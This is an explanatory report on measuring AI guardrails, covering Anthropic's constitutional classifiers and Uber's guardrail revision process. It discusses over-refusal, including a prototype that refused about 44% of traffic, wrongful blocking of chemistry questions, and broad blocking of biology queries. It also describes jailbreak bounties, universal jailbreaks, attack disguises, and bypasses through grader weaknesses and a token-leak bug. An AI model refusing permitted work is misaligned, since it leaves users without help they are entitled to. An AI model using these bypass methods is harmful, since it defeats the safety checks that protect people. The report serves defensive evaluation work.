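In automated red-teaming, one language model attacks another. Anthropic added successful attacks to the classifiers' training data, but many had produced answers that had little to do with the original question, and training on these made the classifiers worse. Anthropic then kept only attacks whose answers resembled an unrestricted model's answer to the original question. It balanced them with harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

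This material improved the prototype, but the team left it out of the revised version. Many of the supposedly harmless questions were too similar to the prohibited categories, which made the labels less reliable. BARRED's generator had similar trouble with cases near the boundary.

### What the permitted categories contribute

The permitted categories supply near-miss negatives, as in HaloGuard's training data, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block every mention of dangerous chemicals. Some use the vocabulary of the prohibited categories in harmless contexts, such as scaling up agricultural production. Others cover harmful subjects that this classifier is meant to ignore, such as building a gun.

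In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues compare classifiers trained with and without data from the permitted categories. Both training sets included the contractors' pool of harmless text. Under the same limits on false positives, the classifiers trained with the permitted categories caught over 40% more attacks.

The experiment therefore holds the refusal rate fixed and measures robustness. Training on permitted categories can improve robustness by letting the developer set a lower threshold. Suppose a classifier scores a cooking question at 0.7 and a disguised attack at 0.6. A threshold high enough to allow the question also lets the attack through. If the training lowers the question's score to 0.2 and the attack still scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 allows the question and blocks the attack.

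The appendix also reports that removing any one group of permitted categories (harmless chemistry, harmful requests on other subjects, or harmless requests on other subjects) reduced performance, especially for the output classifier. In preliminary experiments, the researchers reduced false positives with a refinement loop that added wrongly blocked subjects to the permitted categories and retrained the classifier.

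### The prototype and its bounty

Anthropic tested the prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). This may be too high because it relies partly on hours that testers reported themselves.

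The testers could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten prohibited questions. A language model scored each answer on a list of key information, and the answer passed if it scored at least half as much as answers from an unrestricted model. For most of the programme, testers learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at this standard, though nine answered more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful tester answered six across all of their reports. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question, and four answered the hardest.

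The grading could err in both directions. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grader, so their answers were probably less useful than the scores imply. But testers earned the reward for half the detail, so they had little reason to look for more.

The software developer Simon Willison criticised the focus on a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of why partial success may be much less dangerous. They assume that a would-be weapon maker completes each step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best tester's results, they assume full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The average success rate per step is then

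0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

The chance of completing a 50-step process falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million. This assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody can ask again after a failed step, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. Willison's objection is also stronger for rules where one answer is enough to do harm. For example, bad investment advice from a bank's chatbot can harm a customer even if the same method fails on other questions.

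The prototype's main drawback was that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. If nearly all of that traffic was acceptable, the TNR was about 56%, far below the 90% that Daystrom's loop requires by default. People in the bounty found the prototype hard to break, but it was too strict to deploy.

### The revised version

For the revised version, Sharma and colleagues used a new constitution limited to chemical weapons, with many more permitted categories. They also used more training data and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. They tested this version mainly with generated attacks on ten prohibited questions. To generate the attacks, they combined published jailbreaks, methods from internal red-teaming and changes such as translation, then discarded prompts that didn't work on an unrestricted model. Of the remaining attacks, 5,681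 used methods absent from the training data.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the paper, 86% of 10,000 generated attacks succeeded against Claude alone, and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with the classifiers. The refusal rate on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

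Wrongful refusals were much more common near the boundary. On 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude itself had not refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general academic benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. A professional chemist might find the guardrail quite obstructive even though most users would not notice it.

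The 4.4% also needs some caution because Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds partly to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset. The dataset therefore also served as a validation set, although choosing two thresholds on thousands of prompts probably causes little overfitting. A more serious limitation is that none of the attacks could be adapted to the revised classifiers.

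Researchers also tested classifiers on a random tenth of the prompts that human testers had written for the bounty. These attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude alone and 0.5% with the prototype. Classifiers trained with the revised method on the prototype's constitution did even better, and had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. But the testers had designed their attacks for the prototype and had no chance to look for the new classifiers' weaknesses.

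In the automated tests, no single method of altering the prompts produced answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the revised version also resisted universal jailbreaks. The revised version soon faced a harder test in a public trial.

### A week of public attempts

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. These were probably the revised classifiers or similar ones. Anthropic counted 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Since 339 is also the number of people who passed the first level, the count may exclude those who did not.

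Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days of the demonstration, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline case.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could update them or investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. The grader made some mistakes, and rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of its results.

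The revised version may have been easier to break than the prototype because it refused much less. But the two trials also differed in their questions, feedback and entry rules, and one success compared with none is weak evidence of a difference. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

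Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for breaking an updated version that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in a system of this generation, defining each as a method that gets answers to at least six of eight target questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of these four.

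Part of the problem was that the input and output classifiers worked separately, so neither could recognise harm that was apparent only from the prompt and response together. The researchers made three main changes:

- An exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt.
- A cheap first stage checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computation but doesn't cause a refusal unless the second stage agrees.
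- In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe like Fomin's. It costs very little because the protected model has already computed the activations that the probe reads.

The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

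| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused | Added computing cost, previous generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

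The clearest improvement is the large reduction in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the revised classifiers of 2025.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the previous generation's rate in production, 0.073%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system, but this uses a less comparable baseline, the 0.38-point increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

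The 0.05% rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real requests in the background. This rate includes any correct blocks, so at most 5 in 10,000 requests were false positives. The false positive rate was probably higher for scientists, because the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

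### How much a clean trial proves

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but that rate is based on one discovery. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions between trials, which could account for some of the difference.

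Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour is equally likely to produce one, the trial rules out an average rate above one per 580 hours with 95% confidence, since e^(−1,736/580) is about 5%. One person working full time could still find one every three or four months on average.

The uncertainty is larger than this because hours of effort aren't really interchangeable. The bounty for the two-stage system without a probe produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Expert testers outside the bounty did find some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a trial finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on the testers and their resources.

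The trials also can't give an error rate for ordinary traffic. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean that the guardrail misses 1 in 198,000 violations, because a tester may need thousands of failed attempts to develop a method but can then use it repeatedly. Testers are trying to get prohibited answers, so their prompts can't show how often the guardrail blocks harmless questions, such as a student's chemistry homework. Anthropic's production samples measure refusals but don't count the violations that the guardrail allowed.

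Red-teaming is more useful for finding failures that developers can fix. Failures found in the previous generation of classifiers led to the exchange classifier, and transcripts from human testers also provide difficult test cases. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their probes on about 7,000 such exchanges, all from people whose exchanges were not in the training data. They then used the same set to choose the weights for combining classifiers, so the human attacks also served as a validation set. They recommend regular human red-teaming because relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting. Anthropic now runs its bounty as an ongoing programme, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

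Automated attackers may eventually do much of this red-teaming. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports on a system, announced in October 2026, that searches for weaknesses in classifiers guarding against biological weapons. The comparison with humans covered eight challenges on each of three generations of production classifiers. Anthropic says the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

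If that result holds up, a refinement loop could include an attacker that adapts to each new version of the guardrail, which would be a much harder test than another batch of generated prompts. So far the only evidence is Anthropic's own account, which nobody has independently confirmed. Anthropic has promised a technical report but given no date for it.

### Failures outside the classifier

A classifier can also fail because of the software around it. In the prototype's bounty, an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 tokens of a response after the output classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to this error.

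A much larger gap arose in deployment. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models (described in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging, so the company's usual reviews could not detect the problem. A bounty on the classifiers would not have revealed it either, because its testers used a version with the classifiers switched on.

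Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming. These counts depend on Claude Sonnet 5's classifications, so the actual number of dangerous exchanges may differ.

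## Records from systems in production

After launch, real requests expose mistakes that generated tests missed, and a language model can use those mistakes to draft a better definition. But if one automated loop drafts, tests and deploys the definition, nobody can stop a bad revision. Uber's *Persona Guardrail* describes a process that separates these jobs and gives error rates from production.

### How Uber separates drafting from approval

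Each of Uber's AI agents has its own lists of allowed and blocked requests and replies. For a new agent, a language model reads the agent's code, tools and system prompt and infers which requests the agent should handle. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, recording verdicts on live traffic without enforcing them. Uber adds any legitimate requests that the first list left out.

A later revision can start with a new feature, a new kind of attack or a confirmed error. It goes through these steps:

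1. Uber divides example messages into a discovery pool, used to find improvements, and held-out pools, used to test them. Near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from one attack campaign stay in the same pool. Uber also limits how many examples come from each source, so that one user can't dominate.
2. A component called the proposer groups the errors in the discovery pool and edits a copy of the definition. It can't change labels, approve its own draft or alter the live definition.
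3. The draft has to meet preset thresholds on three held-out sets. The golden set contains clear-cut cases, the adversarial set contains attacks and difficult boundary cases, and the production set comes from live traffic.
4. A person reviews the draft.
5. The draft runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and Uber compares its verdicts with those of the current definition.
6. The draft takes effect in a limited rollout. If it makes things worse, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous definition.

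Uber saves each version as a fixed snapshot, so the reviewer-approved text is what goes live, and the old wording is always available. Reverting a change in the redesigned Prisma AIRS CLI, by contrast, deletes the topic.

The live stages catch a different kind of failure from the held-out sets. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes oversight for business AI systems, points out that a revision can do well on a curated test but worse on unusual real inputs. It suggests sending perhaps 10% of live traffic to the new version and reversing the change automatically if results get worse. Uber doesn't publish the size of its own limited rollouts.

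It also doesn't publish its thresholds, or how many drafts it tests on the same held-out pools before replacing those pools. If the proposer writes dozens of drafts, some could pass by luck even though it never reads the held-out messages.

Another risk comes from a central blocklist of known attacks that all the agents share. A new entry protects every agent at once, but a badly worded one could block acceptable requests to all of them. In the PAGE experiment, adding a blocklist to the revised allowlist more than doubled the false positive rate.

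### One misclassified request

Suppose the bank with the rule against investment advice uses Uber's process, and its guardrail blocks a customer's question, "Which of your savings accounts pays the most interest?" A stronger language model, the judge, reads the definition and the question without seeing the guardrail's verdict, and classifies the question as permitted. A person reviews the disagreement and confirms that the guardrail made a mistake.

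The question and any close rewordings go into the discovery pool. The proposer finds similar errors and adds "questions about the bank's own products" to the allowlist in its draft. This draft allows the savings question but also allows "Should I move my savings into your share fund?", which asks for investment advice about one of the bank's own products. The adversarial set contains a question like that, so the draft fails. A second draft permits "factual questions about the bank's own savings accounts" and passes all three sets.

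The bank's compliance officer approves the new definition. In shadow mode, it allows 40 questions that the current definition blocks, and reviewers find that all 40 are about interest rates or account terms. The bank then enforces the new definition for a small share of customers, sees no problems and extends it to everyone.

The process could also miss this error. If the definition bans questions about "managing funds", the judge may apply it as literally as the guardrail did and agree that the question should be blocked. People check only a sample of the cases where the judge and the guardrail agree, so they might not see the question unless the customer complains.

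### Why block rates are not error rates

An operator can measure a guardrail's block rate without labelling any messages, but the rate is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are prohibited. A guardrail that blocks 95 of the prohibited messages and 105 acceptable ones has a block rate of 2%, and so does one that blocks only 20 prohibited messages and 180 acceptable ones.

Disagreements between an old definition and a new one are also ambiguous, because either could be right. Comparing the two doesn't reveal violations that both miss. *Persona Guardrail* therefore uses block rates and disagreements only to find messages worth investigating. Measuring an error rate requires messages with known labels.

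For unlabelled production messages, Uber has people check the cases where the judge disagrees with the guardrail, plus a sample of the cases where they agree. The operator has to weight these two groups differently. Suppose the judge and guardrail disagree on 1,000 of 100,000 messages. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 150 missed violations. They also read 500 of the 99,000 agreements and find one more, which represents about 198 in the full traffic. The estimate of missed violations therefore rises from 150 to 348, but it is very uncertain because more than half of it comes from one message.

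A test set taken from production isn't necessarily a random sample of traffic either. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) tests content moderation on 1,500 examples derived from a real workload, of which 934 are risky. According to the paper, the set is meant for assessing risk, not for estimating rates in natural traffic. Uber's limits on examples per source similarly make its production set more varied but less like the traffic.

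### Uber's production error rates

According to Uber, the guardrail's false-block rate in production stays under 1% and its false-allow rate under 2% across a variety of agents. *Persona Guardrail* does not report how many messages these rates cover, over what period, or whether they come from the review procedure described above.

It also leaves the denominators unclear. In the PAGE experiment, the false-allow rate is the share of prohibited messages that the guardrail lets through. If the production figure is defined the same way, the TPR in production is above 98%, compared with 95.3% on PAGE. This is possible, since Uber may have improved the definitions and real attacks may be easier to recognise than test attacks. But in the tests Uber used to choose its classifier, the chosen model let through 15% of adversarial requests and 5% of off-topic ones.

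The 2% could instead be a share of all messages. If 5% of messages were prohibited, a guardrail with a TPR of 85% would miss 15% of those, or 0.75% of all messages, which is well within the stated 2%.

Determined attackers can probably succeed more than 2% of the time. Uber had six language models attack the guardrail over several turns, giving them different amounts of information about it. When the most capable attacker knew the exact list of allowed requests, the guardrail blocked just over 85% of its attacks. In the other scenarios, it blocked at least 90%. The attacking models refused to carry out between 17% and 71% of first-turn attacks, so an attacker that refuses less often might get more through.

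Even with no errors in the sample, an operator would need 299 acceptable messages to show with 95% confidence that the false-block rate is below 1%, and 149 prohibited messages to show that the false-allow rate is below 2%. Prohibited messages are harder to get. If 1 message in 1,000 is prohibited, a random sample would need about 149,000 messages to include 149 prohibited ones.

The false-block rate probably also excludes requests that exceed the guardrail's limit of 4,096 tokens. Of 23,738 production prompts, about 500 (2.1%) were over the limit, and the system rejected them before classification. Uber monitors these rejections separately. If most of the rejected prompts were legitimate and the agent never answered them, the length limit could have wrongly blocked more prompts than the classifier did.

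A low false-block rate per message can still affect many conversations. If each check has a false-block rate of 1%, a conversation of 20 requests and 20 replies has a 33% chance of at least one false block, assuming independent errors. Errors probably cluster among users with unusual needs or phrasing, so fewer conversations would be affected, but some users would be blocked repeatedly. *FLAME* (2025), which describes a moderation system used in production, recommends considering session length and cumulative false positives during calibration.

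### A gate for retrained classifiers

Uber mostly revises definitions rather than the classifier. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes a process for retraining a classifier in *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal, Then Building Agents to Beat It*, a 2026 talk for the security conference organiser SecWest. His team had almost no labelled attacks, so it generated harmful prompts covering different goals and disguises and used an automated judge to check the labels. The resulting classifier predicts whether a prompt is harmful, the attacker's goal and how that goal is disguised.

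After launch, real attacks arrived too rarely to keep improving the classifier. The team therefore has AI agents continuously invent attacks, disguise them in several ways at once and send them to the live classifier. The next round of training includes the attacks it was verified to have missed and the legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked. The retrained classifier replaces the current one only if recall does not drop and false positives stay within a set limit.

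The gate depends on the prompts used to measure recall, so a model can maintain its recall on known attacks and still miss kinds that the agents never try. According to the talk's abstract, the agents found confident misses and unnecessary refusals that the offline metrics had not shown. The abstract gives no figures for recall, the budget or the number of failures. It also doesn't mention human approval, shadow mode or a limited rollout, all of which Uber requires.

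A small increase in the false positive rate can create much more work for the people who review flagged items. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a phishing filter that sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day at a false positive rate of 1%, and 750 at 1.5%. On a test with 200 acceptable emails, these rates would produce two and three false positives on average, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. An operator would need nearly 3,000 acceptable emails to have a good chance of detecting it.

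Someone also has to sort real failures from false ones before the classifier is retrained on machine-made attacks. The abstract calls this a false-positive triage problem but doesn't quantify it. Suppose the agents write 10,000 prompts that are meant to be harmful, but 500 turn out to be harmless. The classifier correctly allows those 500 and misses 190 (2%) of the other 9,500. It appears to have missed 690 attacks, but only 28% of these are real misses. Retraining on all 690 would teach it to block acceptable prompts. An automated judge can remove many of the false failures, but if it misapplies the rule, it will keep some of them and discard some real ones.

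### A labeler built in an hour

Dave Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, describes a guardrail that took far less time to build. Willner co-founded Zentropi, which develops the tool he used, so he has a commercial interest in its success. At the time, users were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Willner wanted a labeler to block such requests.

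He described what he wanted to catch and supplied real examples from X. Zentropi then generated a policy for CoPE, its small labelling model. The first solid draft took 30 minutes, and refining the edge cases took another 30. According to Willner, the labeler handles coded language, hypothetical questions and several languages, and does not flag requests for new images of fictional characters.

Willner reports that the labeler performs well on the examples from X but gives no accuracy figure. He had not tested it on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy on different examples. He responds that an operator can "simply revise the policy" instead of retraining a model.

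Easy revision, which Uber also relies on, is useful only after someone has found the error. Willner's labeler is supposed to catch the single-word command "strip", and an operator would have to find out whether it also blocks "strip the wallpaper from this photo of my kitchen". After changing the policy, the operator would have to check that the labeler still catches the original requests. The model can rewrite a policy in minutes, but collecting and labelling new examples may take much longer. Willner spent more time finding examples than drafting the policy.

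The second dataset should ideally come from a different source. More than half of the Grok requests analysed in the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* contained similar or repeated language. This supports Willner's view that the requests are easy to recognise, but it also means that two random samples could contain many near-copies of the same requests, so a good score on the second might add little evidence beyond the first. Other real requests had been collected before Willner's article. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed 50,000 of them and came out in early January, though he may not have had access to the data.

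A platform with no protection against ongoing abuse might reasonably prefer an untested labeler to none. It could start blocking requests with the labeler immediately, review a random sample of blocked and allowed requests, and use the reviewed requests as the missing second dataset.

### Scores before and after launch

The most useful record would include a guardrail's score before launch and its error rate on labelled traffic afterwards. Uber publishes benchmark results and production rates, but not for the same agents. Other records allow narrower comparisons.

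*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication, such as repeated boilerplate. In offline tests it caught all six faulty outputs and flagged none of the four acceptable ones. On its first production run, in shadow mode, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. If the monitor had been enforcing its verdicts, this false alarm would have recurred every day.

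The developers changed the rule that day, reran the offline tests and got the same perfect score. The tests had therefore detected neither the problem nor the repair. This isn't surprising, since they included only four acceptable outputs, and zero errors in four cases is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 53%. The monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. This is good evidence that the false alarms had stopped, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication, since there may have been none during that time.

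Simulated traffic can supply larger numbers of requests. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard against users reaching data or functions they have no right to, reports that the guard blocked none of 1,732 simulated legitimate requests. It gives a 95% upper bound of 0.22% on the false positive rate. Readers can check this figure, unlike Uber's, because the paper gives the number and source of the requests. But the bound applies only to traffic from that simulator. In a separate test, an automated browser caused no false positives, but it reached parts of the application that the simulated requests had not covered.

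*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports 73% precision and 69% recall for a guardrail on a deliberately difficult test set. The paper warns against treating these figures as production rates and lists testing on representative traffic as future work.

Anthropic's records give refusal rates rather than error rates. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the previous-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. A developer can use this method to limit refusals before launch, with real conversations instead of generated prompts. The 0.1% isn't a false positive rate, because some of the refused conversations may deserve refusal.

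Anthropic has also reported fewer false positives from its classifiers after launch. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company claimed in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by half since May of that year. Neither ratio shows how many false positives remained.

In a later case, the guardrail was deliberately too broad. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Blocked queries went to a less capable model instead of being refused, so false positives harmed users less. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to detail which harmless uses were exempt, consulted internal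 and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier.

In Anthropic's testing, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related queries to the other model. This figure measures only the drop in blocked queries, so a classifier that blocked nothing would have scored 100%. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research queries, but doesn't report how many the classifier misses or whether that number rose.
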